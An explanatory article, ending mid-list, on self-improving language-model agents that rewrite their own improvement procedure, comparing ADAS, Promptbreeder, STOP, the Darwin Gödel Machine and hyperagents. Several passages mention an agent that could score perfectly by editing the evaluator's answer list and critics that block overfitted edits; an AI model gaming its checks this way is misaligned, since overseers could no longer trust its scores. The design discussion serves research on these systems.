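# Self-referential language-model agents that edit their own improvement procedure

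## Agents, scaffolds and self-improvement loops

A self-improving language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and rewrites parts of itself to carry them out better. The idea predates language models. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines might be the last invention people need to make, and researchers have proposed concrete mechanisms since at least the 1980s (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Language models made the idea practical because they can read and write the code that makes up such an agent. In most of these agents, people write the rewriting procedure, and it stays the same for the whole run. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a design called a hyperagent, in which the agent can rewrite that procedure too.

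### The model and the scaffold

A language model is a function that takes text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set by training. In the agents described here, the weights don't change during a run, and the model retains nothing from one call to the next. For the agent to remember something, other software has to include it in the text of a later call.

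An agent's scaffold, which many authors call a harness, is the software that holds its prompts (standing instructions sent with each call), memory, tools and control logic (the code that decides what happens next). A tool is an operation that the model can request, such as running a shell command or opening a file. Ren and colleagues write an agent at time $t$ as $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold.

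Tools let the program act as well as answer, which makes it an agent. The scaffold assembles the text for a call, and the model replies with a request for a tool. The scaffold then executes the request and adds the result to the text of the next call. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The first version of such an agent can be very small. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, began with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

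An agent of this kind can improve through further training or through edits to its scaffold. Further training changes the weights, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does. Editing the scaffold leaves the weights unchanged ($\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$) and is usually quicker and easier to undo. A scaffold edit can change the model's input, the tools it can request and how the program handles its replies, but not how the model responds to a given text.

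### The loop in five steps

A paper-review agent receives the full text of a research paper and must answer "accept" or "reject". Its score is the share of papers on which it matches a real conference's decision. If the first version makes a single call to the model and returns a paragraph of criticism unchanged, the scoring code finds neither word in the required place and records a failure for every paper. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues report that their first paper-review agent scored 0.0 on the test papers because nothing in it put the reply into the required format. They describe this as an interface failure, which is little evidence of how well the model can review papers.

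A self-improvement loop repairs such an agent in five steps.

1. **Run.** The *task agent*, the part of the program that does the scored task, reads a batch of papers and answers. The program saves a log of each attempt.
2. **Score.** The *evaluator*, a body of fixed code and data, compares the answers with the real decisions and returns a number, here zero.
3. **Propose a change.** The *meta agent*, the part that rewrites agents, reads the logs and scores and settles on a change. In this case it might demand a one-word verdict and add a few lines of code that extract the verdict from the reply.
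4. **Write it.** The meta agent edits the files. The old version is the parent and the new one is the child.
5. **Keep or discard.** The child grades papers in its turn, the evaluator scores it, and a selection rule decides whether it stays available for later rounds.

The child's logs then become input for the next round. The meta agent is normally also a language-model agent, with tools for reading and editing files. "Task agent" and "meta agent" are roles, and one program can fill both, as the coding agent in the DGM does.

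Authors divide up this loop differently, which can confuse a reader who compares papers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, compress one round into a formula:

$$A_{t+1} = R\big(A_t,\ (F \circ P)(A_t)\big)$$

Here $P$ builds a candidate from the current system, $F$ obtains feedback on it, and $R$ selects what to retain. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "Improver" for everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The term *improvement procedure* is narrower. It covers how a new version is proposed and written, which is $P$ in the formula and steps 3 and 4 in the list, but not scoring or selection. An agent may therefore be free to rewrite its whole improvement procedure while much of its "Improver" stays fixed.

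### Why a fixed proposer limits the loop

The format error is easy to see in the logs, and almost any competent proposer will fix it. The remaining errors are harder. Suppose the repaired grader accepts nearly every paper, and the meta agent is designed to read only the latest logs and change only the prompt. The meta agent tells the grader to be stricter, and the grader then rejects nearly everything, so in the next round the meta agent tells it to be more lenient. A record of which past instructions worked would help, as would a second model call to check the first verdict. The meta agent can't add either, however many rounds it gets, because it can change only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues make the general point in *Hyperagents* that a base system can improve only within the boundaries set by its meta agent's design.

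How tight those boundaries are depends on the design. A fixed meta agent that calls a strong model and may edit any file can produce large gains, so rising scores alone do not show whether the improvement procedure is changing. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the whole field. A system can keep producing better agents under a fixed update strategy, and those gains do not establish that it has become better at producing further ones. The literature usually calls the stronger property *recursive* self-improvement, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

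Adding more meta agents, each improving the one below it, may well help, but no finite number of them removes the limit. A second meta agent might give the paper grader's editor the memory it lacks, but people designed that agent too, and its fixed design now limits the system. A third could improve the second, but its own design would be fixed in turn. This problem is called the infinite regress of meta-levels, because however many levels are added, none of the others can change the top one.

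The proposed solution is self-reference. If the meta agent can edit its own code, changing how it makes changes is just another edit, and no higher level is needed. Zhang and colleagues concede that every working system has some part it cannot edit, such as its hardware or objective. In their experiments, the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the task data or the language model. Keeping the evaluator fixed prevents the agent from getting a perfect score by editing the list of correct decisions instead of learning to grade papers.

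Letting a system rewrite its meta agent also adds a risk, because a bad edit there can spoil every version that descends from it, while a bad edit to the task agent spoils only one version's answers. A self-referential system therefore needs a way to tell good changes to itself from bad ones. EURISKO, an early example that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, lacked one. It stored its problem-solving rules as objects that it could rewrite and test, but according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

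### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest criterion for self-modification in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The paper describes a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves.

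The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher. The initial code also contains axioms, from which the proofs must start. They describe the hardware, the initial code itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is the quantity that the machine has to maximise. A typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards $r$ from the present moment to the end of the machine's life at time $T$:

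$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher works systematically through pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a candidate proof. It looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of it, including the proof searcher. The rewrite can even change the utility function, provided the change is an improvement under the old one.

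The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the present code. Keeping it means continuing to search, so this value already takes account of every better rewrite that the search might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the utility function that people supplied and assuming that the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side counts the rewards that follow from everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites, so one proof covers the effect on all subsequent self-modification. This removes the regress of meta-levels, which in Schmidhuber's words "are automatically collapsed into one".

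### From proofs to tests

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and Schmidhuber described two limits on what one could do. First, by Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over improvements that are real but unprovable. Second, a machine with finite time and memory cannot use an improvement whose proof is too long for it to find. Schmidhuber did not think the first limit should worry anyone, since humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That reply seems too quick, since engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked when tried.

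For an agent built on a language model, the difficulty starts earlier, with the axioms. To prove that a new instruction will help the paper grader, we would need premises that imply how the model will reply to papers it has not yet seen. Nobody has such premises, even with full access to the model's weights. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool that runs tests. Its effect on a coding agent depends on the task and how the model was trained, so a tool that seems certain to help may confuse the agent in some setups. They conclude that proving such a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. A stronger theorem prover would not help much, because it would start from the same premises. Schmidhuber rightly observes that a proof need only show which of two options is better, without computing the value of either, and that some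 cases should be easy, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine, but few edits to a prompt or a tool are that simple.

The DGM replaces the proof with a trial. It makes the change, runs the new version on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule), and checks the score. Zhang and colleagues compare this with biological evolution, which tries out mutations without verifying them beforehand. The DGM also returns to a practice from the 1990s, when Schmidhuber and others built learners that modified themselves and then undid the changes that had not increased their rate of reward. The Gödel machine's proofs were supposed to replace slow tests of this kind. Schmidhuber was thinking of a machine with a single life, which would use up all its time completely testing one way of behaving. A benchmark avoids this problem because every new version of the grader can be given the same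 hundred papers, and a failed version uses up only computing time.

The exchange has two drawbacks. A benchmark score is evidence about the tasks that produced it and does not guarantee performance on others. The score also measures how well the child does the task, whereas the target theorem covered a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. A child can therefore grade papers better than its parent but be worse at producing the next version, unless the task requires the same skills as rewriting an agent.

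### Training, validation and test tasks

Scores guide the loop, so it matters which tasks they come from. The meta agent is allowed to read the results of *training tasks* when it looks for a change, and after many rounds it may write rules that fit only those papers. *Validation tasks* guard against this because their scores help decide which versions become parents. But always picking the version with the highest validation score also favours versions that were merely lucky on those tasks. Researchers therefore keep a third set, the *held-out test tasks*, outside the loop and use it only for the final evaluation of the chosen versions.

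In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues used 100 papers each for training, validation and testing. For coding, they had 60 training tasks, 165 test tasks and no validation set, so versions became parents based on their training scores. The final coding score still comes from unseen tasks.

Two coding benchmarks recur in this work:

- **SWE-bench** gives the agent a Python code repository and a real issue from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tests that the agent cannot see check whether its edits resolve the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset from which people have removed the unsolvable tasks.
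- **Polyglot** has tasks in several programming languages, among them C++, Rust and Python, in which the agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in one file and succeeds only if every test passes.

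## Telling a fixed improvement procedure from an editable one

Two self-improving agents can follow the same five steps and have similar reported gains, yet differ in what their edits can change. The test is whether an edit from an earlier round could have changed the program that writes the system's next version. If no edit could, the system is a fixed-procedure loop, no matter how thoroughly it rewrites its task agent. In many systems, edits can change some of the improvement procedure, but the rest stays as people wrote it.

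Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, express the two extremes as formulas. In slightly different notation, let $x_t$ be the agent's way of doing tasks in round $t$, $q_t$ its score, and $m$ the procedure that updates it. A fixed-procedure loop has the form

$$x_{t+1} = m(x_t,\ q_t)$$

and a fully self-referential system has the form

$$(x_{t+1},\ m_{t+1}) = m_t(g,\ q_t,\ x_t,\ m_t)$$

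where $g$ is a goal stated in words. In the self-referential case $m$ carries a time subscript, because each round may replace it. It also appears among its own inputs, since a procedure has to read its own code before it can rewrite it.

A growing log can make a fixed procedure look editable. In round 50, a meta agent may propose changes that it could not have proposed in round 1 because it has more results to read, even though its instructions for using them are the same. Xie (2026) gives a strict rule in *Dalek*, a design for agents that construct their own successors. Xie argues that for self-improvement to count as the machine's own, the rules that produce a successor must be part of the machine, and the successor must inherit them. If an outside script constructs the successor, that ability belongs to the host, meaning whatever the machine takes as given. For a system with an archive,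 the check is whether the files a child inherits include the code and prompts that will write the grandchild. Xie also addresses the apparent paradox of a procedure that rewrites itself. The current rules stay fixed while they build the successor, and revised rules take effect only in the successor.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts systems by whether they change memory, tools, context, agent code, the harness or the model. The category alone does not determine whether a system's improvement procedure is fixed or editable, because two systems can both edit "agent code" while only one of them can change how it makes the edits.

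### ADAS: a fixed meta agent

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used one language-model agent, the meta agent, to program others. They call the research area ADAS and their algorithm Meta Agent Search, though later authors also use ADAS for the algorithm. The meta agent writes a single Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. A framework of fewer than 100 lines supplies basic operations such as calling the model. The function may contain any code, so the meta agent can invent new prompts, sequences of calls, and ways to vote on answers or check them.

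In each round, the meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea in words and turns it into code. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is novel. The evaluator runs the new agent on validation tasks, and if the code crashes, the meta agent can try up to five times to fix it. The agent then joins the archive with its score. Hu and colleagues ran 30 rounds with GPT-4 as the meta agent and the weaker GPT-3.5 inside the task agents. On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the best agent answered 53.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven human-designed agents.

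*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) writes out this kind of loop as an algorithm, and its central step shows where the boundary lies:

$$f_t \sim \Pi(\,\cdot \mid \phi(A))$$

Here $A$ is the archive, $\phi$ selects the part of it to show the meta agent, $\Pi$ is the meta agent and $f_t$ is the new agent. The archive grows and the agents change, but $\phi$ and $\Pi$ have no time subscript because they stay fixed. A fixed procedure can still build on its own results. In a run on visual puzzles, the best agent had an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. But no discovery could change the meta agent's instructions for using the archive. Hu and colleagues noted that the same method could improve the meta agent, since it is also an agent, and left this "higher-order ADAS" for future work.

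### Promptbreeder: evolving the prompts that change prompts

Promptbreeder is a year older than ADAS and edits much less of the task agent, but its edits reach part of the improvement procedure. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolve two kinds of text. A task prompt $P$ tells the model how to answer questions. A mutation prompt $M$ tells the model how to change a task prompt, and can be as simple as "Make a variant of the prompt." The system changes each kind of text by placing an instruction in front of it and calling the model:

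$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

The plus sign joins two pieces of text. $H$ is a hyper-mutation prompt, a request for the model to summarise and improve the instruction that follows it. $H$ never changes, so Promptbreeder adds only one editable level.

The system keeps a population of 50 units, each with a mutation prompt and usually two task prompts. It draws two units, scores each on 100 training questions, and overwrites the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. Only the task prompts affect the score, so a mutation prompt survives when the task prompts stored with it do well. A useful mutation prompt can therefore be lost if its task prompts score poorly.

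People also fixed the nine kinds of mutation, the equal chance of using each, the tournament and the order of the model calls. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder adapts the content of the prompts but not the prompting algorithm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it reached 83.9% in 2023, compared with 80.2% for a contemporary method with a single fixed mutation prompt.

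That 3.7-point difference does not isolate the effect of evolving the mutation prompts, because the two methods differ in other ways too. Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential operations one at a time and found that nearly every removal hurt performance. But the most useful of these operations was rewording the task prompts at the start of a run, before any mutation prompt had evolved.

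### STOP: an improver applied to itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) makes a whole program editable. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with an *improver*, a short program $I$ that takes a scoring function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that should score higher:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The solution is itself a piece of code. The first improver asks the model for several revised versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also code, so it can serve as the solution that needs improving, provided that it has a score of its own. Zelikman and colleagues define that score, the meta-utility $\hat{u}$, as the average result when the improver works on a set $D$ of ordinary tasks:

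$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

One round of self-improvement is then a single line:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

The current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the quantity to raise. Its output becomes the improver for the next round, so the edits can change how many candidates the improver requests, what it asks for and how it chooses among them. After ten rounds with GPT-4, one improver kept its three best solutions and varied the randomness of its requests according to what had worked. The model, the scoring functions and the outer loop that repeats this step stay fixed.

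The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, and its label marks whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and a program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on unseen puzzles rose over the first few rounds, but it fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more, even though the first improver had scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%).

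When Zelikman and colleagues examined what went wrong, they found that GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable strategies, such as a genetic algorithm, but its code for them was too simple or incorrect. Some of its strategies were harmless on a short puzzle solution but destructive on the longer improver. For example, one replaced strings at random with a small probability per line, so it did more damage to longer code. When most candidate improvers damage the solutions they work on, an improver that accidentally returns its input unchanged scores higher than the others. Once selected, it returns itself unchanged in every later round, which stops progress altogether. Mixtral declined more slowly because many of its edits were small and mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

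These models are from 2023, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best. The experiment still separates being able to edit the improver from being able to edit it well. All three models had the same editable program and the same loop, so each could change the improver, but the quality of the changes depended on the model. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, with no archive to return to after a bad round.

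### Gödel Agent and SICA: agents that edit their own code

In STOP, the improver and the solution it works on are separate programs, while Gödel Agent uses one program for both. It reads its own functions from the memory of the running Python process and replaces them there (monkey patching). At each step, the model chooses to read the agent's current code, test the current way of doing tasks, rewrite code, or call the improvement function again. The rewritten code can include the function that chooses the actions, and the next call then runs the new version. If an edit causes an error, the program abandons the current sequence and passes the error message to the next step.

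This design lets the agent edit its improvement procedure but not its goal, its scoring function or the model's weights, so Yin and colleagues' description of it as self-improvement without any limitation is too strong. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with hyperagents, as systems whose modification procedure is editable.

In 2024, Yin and colleagues compared ADAS, whose meta agent is fixed, with Gödel Agent, which can edit its own improvement procedure. They used a version of Gödel Agent restricted to GPT-3.5. It answered 64.2% of the MGSM questions correctly, against 53.4% for ADAS. On the other three benchmarks, which covered reading comprehension, general knowledge and science, its lead was at most 1.5 points and the confidence intervals overlapped.

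The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is a coding agent that is given its own codebase to improve. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, with slightly less time per problem. The paper also reports that the model struggled to propose changes that were both new and feasible, even though it could edit the agent's own code. Poor suggestions early in a run may have made results vary more between runs. SICA always builds on its best version so far, so earlier edits affect later ones.

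### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM also has one coding agent that both does the tasks and edits itself. Where SICA always modifies its best version, the DGM can also choose weaker ones from its archive. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues write the central step of their algorithm as

$$c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p)$$

where $p$ is the parent and $c$ the child. The parent appears twice because it is both the program that does the editing and the program that gets edited. The child inherits the edited code and uses it when its own turn comes to produce a new version.

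The formula leaves out a step in which a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure before the parent edits anything. o1 receives the agent's source code, the log of a failed task, the agent's attempted solution, and the hidden tests with their results. It is instructed to propose one improvement that would help with any repository, in the form of a GitHub issue. The parent then receives this text as its assignment and changes its own code to carry it out.

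People wrote the diagnosis prompt, and no version of the agent can change it. Besides questions, the prompt contains design advice, such as recommending general tools over specialised ones, warning against forcing the agent to use a particular tool, and forbidding a type of endless loop. These rules shaped every assignment. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call this step the bottleneck of the DGM, because the system can only carry out improvements that the fixed step proposes. The earlier DGM paper presents keeping the step fixed as a practical choice. The team found that o1 reasoned better than other available models, and saw no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do its own diagnosis. People also fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

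In 2025, the best agent after 80 rounds had raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Some edits improved tools. The first agent could only display or overwrite whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace a particular string. Other edits changed the workflow, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them.

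A later system has surpassed these scores, reaching 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). That system used a different model, so we can't tell from the scores which design is better. The size of a gain is also a poor basis for comparing designs, because it depends on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a minimal agent. Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools while it works on an issue, started at 70.6% and gained less than five points, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*.

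A comparison within the DGM paper bears more directly on the editable procedure. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent, $g_0$, made every edit:

$$c = g_0.\mathrm{modify}(p)$$

Fixing the editor turns the DGM into a fixed-procedure loop with the same archive and the same kind of tasks. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, achieving 19 of the 30 points that the DGM gained. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, both versions started from 14.0%, and the fixed editor reached 28.0% while the DGM reached 38.0%. The remaining gap, 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, is the best estimate in the paper of what self-editing added. Three DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there looks larger than chance. However, that spread covers only the DGM, not the version with the fixed editor.

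### When task skill carries over to self-editing

The DGM scores agents on coding tasks, never on how well they edit themselves. It relies on the assumption that a better score indicates better coding ability, and that better coding ability makes an agent better at self-editing. The new file-editing tool, for example, lets an agent replace one string without overwriting the whole file, so the agent makes fewer mistakes in someone else's repository. The agent uses the same tool on its own source code, so the edit that raised its score should also make its next self-edit more reliable.

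The fixed, handwritten diagnosis step limits the DGM, but it makes more plausible the assumption that agents that do better on SWE-bench are also better at editing themselves. The step gives the agent a written description of a problem and asks for a code change, much as a SWE-bench task does. Working out what is wrong with an agent and which change would help is a different skill, which SWE-bench hardly tests, and o1 does most of this diagnosis in the DGM.

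Some evidence suggests that self-editing became more reliable. In the DGM, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. But the rate was also 32.5% when the agent edited itself without an archive, always working from its latest usable version, so self-editing alone does not explain the DGM's higher rate.

The assumption fails when the scored task has little to do with programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of poetry. Suppose the DGM's agent wrote poems and a judge scored them. An edit that adds advice about metre may raise the score without making the agent better at reading logs or changing code, the skills it uses to edit itself. An edit could also make the agent worse at programming, and the poetry score would not reveal it. The DGM discards children that have lost the ability to edit code, which catches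 a complete loss but not a gradual decline.

STOP shows that skill at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee skill at self-improvement, even when both involve code. Randomly replacing strings did little harm to short puzzle solutions but seriously damaged the improver. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can be better at ordinary tasks without being better at improving itself. Their meta-utility measures how well a program improves other programs, which is closer to self-improvement than a plain task score but still an indirect measure of it.

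Hyperagents can edit their whole meta agent, including the part that decides what to change. An agent that writes poems could then improve its programming tools even if the edit didn't also improve its poems. But the score would still measure only the poems, so a better meta agent wouldn't raise the score until the agent's descendants wrote better poems.

### Loops that retrain the model

Some systems improve by training the model on data it has produced. Liu and colleagues describe several, including STaR, which trains a model on its own filtered reasoning, and Absolute Zero, in which the model invents tasks and checks the answers by running code. A better model can generate better data for the next round, but people usually write the rule that turns the data into new weights, including the filter, the quantity to optimise and the training algorithm. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues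 similarly note that the programs that taught themselves Go and chess through self-play reached superhuman strength with a learning algorithm that people had designed and that never changed.

### Harness evolution in 2026

Many of the harness-evolution methods of 2026 still use a fixed improvement procedure. They rewrite an agent's entire scaffold, but the scaffold cannot change the procedure that rewrites it. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual loop, in which a language model proposes several new harnesses and the highest-scoring one becomes the next starting point. This loop works like ADAS, except that it accumulates changes in a single harness.

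RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, addresses a weakness of that loop, which is that harnesses tend to fit the particular tasks used for scoring. It restricts both proposals and selection:

- A limit on the number of edits in one proposal falls over the course of the run.
- A critic, which is another call to a language model, reads each change before testing and rejects those that contain answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
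- An acceptance rule requires a candidate to score no worse than the best so far, within a margin for noise, and to justify any extra cost with a higher score.
- A pruner identifies components that have stopped producing gains, so that the proposer can delete them.

Xia and colleagues correctly describe the harness as fully editable, since its prompts, tools, memory and control flow can all change. But the proposer, critic, pruner and acceptance rule are outside the harness and stay fixed. The schedule that lowers the limit on edits is also fixed, because people chose it in advance. RRSI gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the coding benchmark that guided its edits, and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which it had not used. Keeping the critic fixed protects it from edits that might weaken it and let through the overfitted proposals it is meant to stop.

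*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) makes a different compromise, with one more editable level. The same frozen model operates a task harness, acts as an *evolver* that rewrites the harness, and acts as a *meta-evolver* that rewrites the evolver's strategy. The strategy covers which earlier version to start from and which candidates to keep, so the meta-evolver can edit some of the selection process as well as how proposals are made. Zhou froze the meta-evolver's own code to prevent unrestricted self-reference, so the system, like Promptbreeder, has a fixed top level.

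Zhou's system improved on its initial harness by 15.0 to 39.3 percentage points in four text-based games. It made no progress on another game that was beyond the model's ability. These gains are measured against the initial harness, so they do not show how much came from the meta-evolver and how much from ordinary harness editing.

### The systems compared

The table orders the systems by how much of the improvement procedure they edit. The model's weights and the task scoring stay fixed in all of them. The last row is the DGM rebuilt with hyperagents.

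| System | Editable parts that do the task | Editable parts of the improvement procedure | Other parts that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS (2024) | Code of the task agent | None | Meta agent, its instructions, search loop |
| RRSI (2026) | Whole harness | None | Proposer, critic, pruner, acceptance rule |
| Promptbreeder (2023) | Task prompts | Mutation prompts | Hyper-mutation prompt, kinds of mutation, tournament |
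| Hierarchical Self-Improvement (2026) | Whole task harness | Evolver's strategy | Meta-evolver |
| STOP (2023) | Solution program | Whole improver program | Outer loop |
| SICA (2025) | Agent's codebase | The same codebase, which also makes the edits | Rule of building on the best version |
| DGM (2025) | Agent's codebase | The same codebase, which carries out the edits | Diagnosis step, parent selection, archive rules |
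| Gödel Agent (2024) | Code for doing tasks | Code for choosing and making edits | Goal |
| DGM-H (2026) | Task agent | Whole meta agent, including diagnosis | Parent selection, in the main experiments |

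## What "metacognitive" self-modification means and how to check the label

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call an agent's changes to its own improvement procedure "metacognitive self-modification". In psychology, metacognition means knowing about and regulating one's own thinking. An agent can do that without being able to edit its improvement procedure, and vice versa, so readers can't tell from the label whether the procedure changed during a run.

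### Metacognition in psychology

*The future of metacognition research* retells a classroom example from the psychologist John Flavell. Children studied some material until they said they were ready to recall it. The older children were usually right, but the younger ones usually misjudged their own memory and stopped studying too early.

Flavell (1979), in *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring*, defined metacognitive knowledge as stored beliefs about oneself and others as thinkers, about tasks, and about strategies. The other half of metacognition is regulation, which most accounts divide into planning, monitoring and evaluation, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition*. Psychologists also describe a loop in which monitoring informs control. For example, a paper grader might report low confidence in a verdict (monitoring), which triggers a second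 reading of the paper (control).

Language-model researchers use the word more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition and noted that many papers apply the term to any agent that reflects on its output and revises it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore applies three questions to each finding: what the system monitors, how we know, and whether the result affects later steps.

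### Who controls the learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, apply the concept to how an agent learns. Their framework has three components:

- *Metacognitive knowledge* covers the agent's abilities, the demands of its tasks and the available ways of learning. For the paper grader, it might include the fact that checklists have worked better than instructions to be strict.
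- *Metacognitive planning* decides what to learn next and how to learn it.
- *Metacognitive evaluation* judges whether the learning plan worked and revises it.

Metacognitive learning is *intrinsic* when the agent performs these functions and *extrinsic* when its designers impose them through a fixed mechanism. Liu and van der Schaar base the distinction on who makes the decisions during learning, so learning can be intrinsic even though people program every agent, including any instruction to reflect.

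Many systems combine intrinsic and extrinsic parts. In STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, nearly everything is extrinsic. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task, so its knowledge and planning are largely intrinsic. But it acquires every skill through the same human-designed loop and never evaluates whether another way of learning would work better. Liu and van der Schaar similarly distinguish reflection on a task, in which an agent reviews a failed attempt to do better at that task, from metacognitive reflection, in which it evaluates whether its way of learning is working.

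Liu and van der Schaar argue that extrinsic mechanisms fail when tasks change, because a method designed for one domain may not suit another. They argue that these mechanisms also fail when the agent improves and its designers' assumptions about a weaker version no longer hold. The evidence for intrinsic control is still limited. Voyager did better than versions with externally guided learning, including one that followed an expert's curriculum, but Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their wider claim needs systematic study.

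### Reflecting without editing, and editing without reflecting

The definition in *Hyperagents* is narrower. It requires that the mechanism that produces improvements can itself change, and it does not mention self-assessment.

MARS (Metacognitive Agent Reflective Self-improvement) reflects on its failures but cannot edit its improver. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pipeline with three phases. First, an analyser model records the question type, topics, error type and root cause for each question the agent got wrong. The pipeline then groups failures that share a question type and topics. Finally, the analyser writes advice for each group, which the pipeline adds to the agent's prompt, giving larger groups more weight. With GPT-3.5 and step-by-step prompting, the best variant raised the score on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, from 74.5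 to 81.6.

MARS uses its diagnosis to change later behaviour, so it has both monitoring and control. But people wrote the phases, the grouping rule and the list of six error types, and no diagnosis can change them. The analyser must assign every failure to exactly one of the six types, which include calculation errors, misreadings and gaps in knowledge. None covers a correct answer in the wrong format, the fault that caused the first paper grader to score zero, whereas a hyperagent could add a category for it.

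Promptbreeder, by contrast, changes part of its improvement procedure without any self-assessment. When the model rewrites a mutation prompt, its input includes no scores and no record of how well the prompt has worked.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, describes self-modification along two independent dimensions. The first is how deep a change reaches, for example whether it alters a low-level rule or the mechanism that changes such rules. The second is whether the system's representation of itself helps to cause the change. Koch calls a change "reflexive" if such a representation helps to select or carry it out, and "blind" if none is involved. A meta agent that reads its own code before editing it is therefore reflexive. Reading the code shows the agent how it works, but it still needs results to judge how well it works.

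Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents began with only an instruction to modify the codebase and later wrote monitoring code that nobody had requested. One hyperagent tracked how often its paper grader gave each verdict and flagged cases where one verdict dominated. At one point the grader accepted 99% of papers. After the hyperagent detected and corrected this bias, the grader's accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Another addition planned around the remaining budget, recommending fundamental changes when more than five rounds were left and cautious ones when two or fewer were. A hyperagent can therefore develop something close to metacognition in the psychological sense, but making the improver editable does not guarantee this.

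### A three-part check

Zhang and colleagues' definition shifts between saying that the improvement mechanism is open to modification, that the agent modifies it, and that the agent improves it. A system could meet the weakest version in a run where the mechanism never changed. Three questions separate what a design allows from what happened:

1. Can the system edit its improvement procedure? Find the code and prompts that write the next version, and check whether the agent's edits can reach them.
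2. Did the system edit it? Compare those files, not the logs, across versions.
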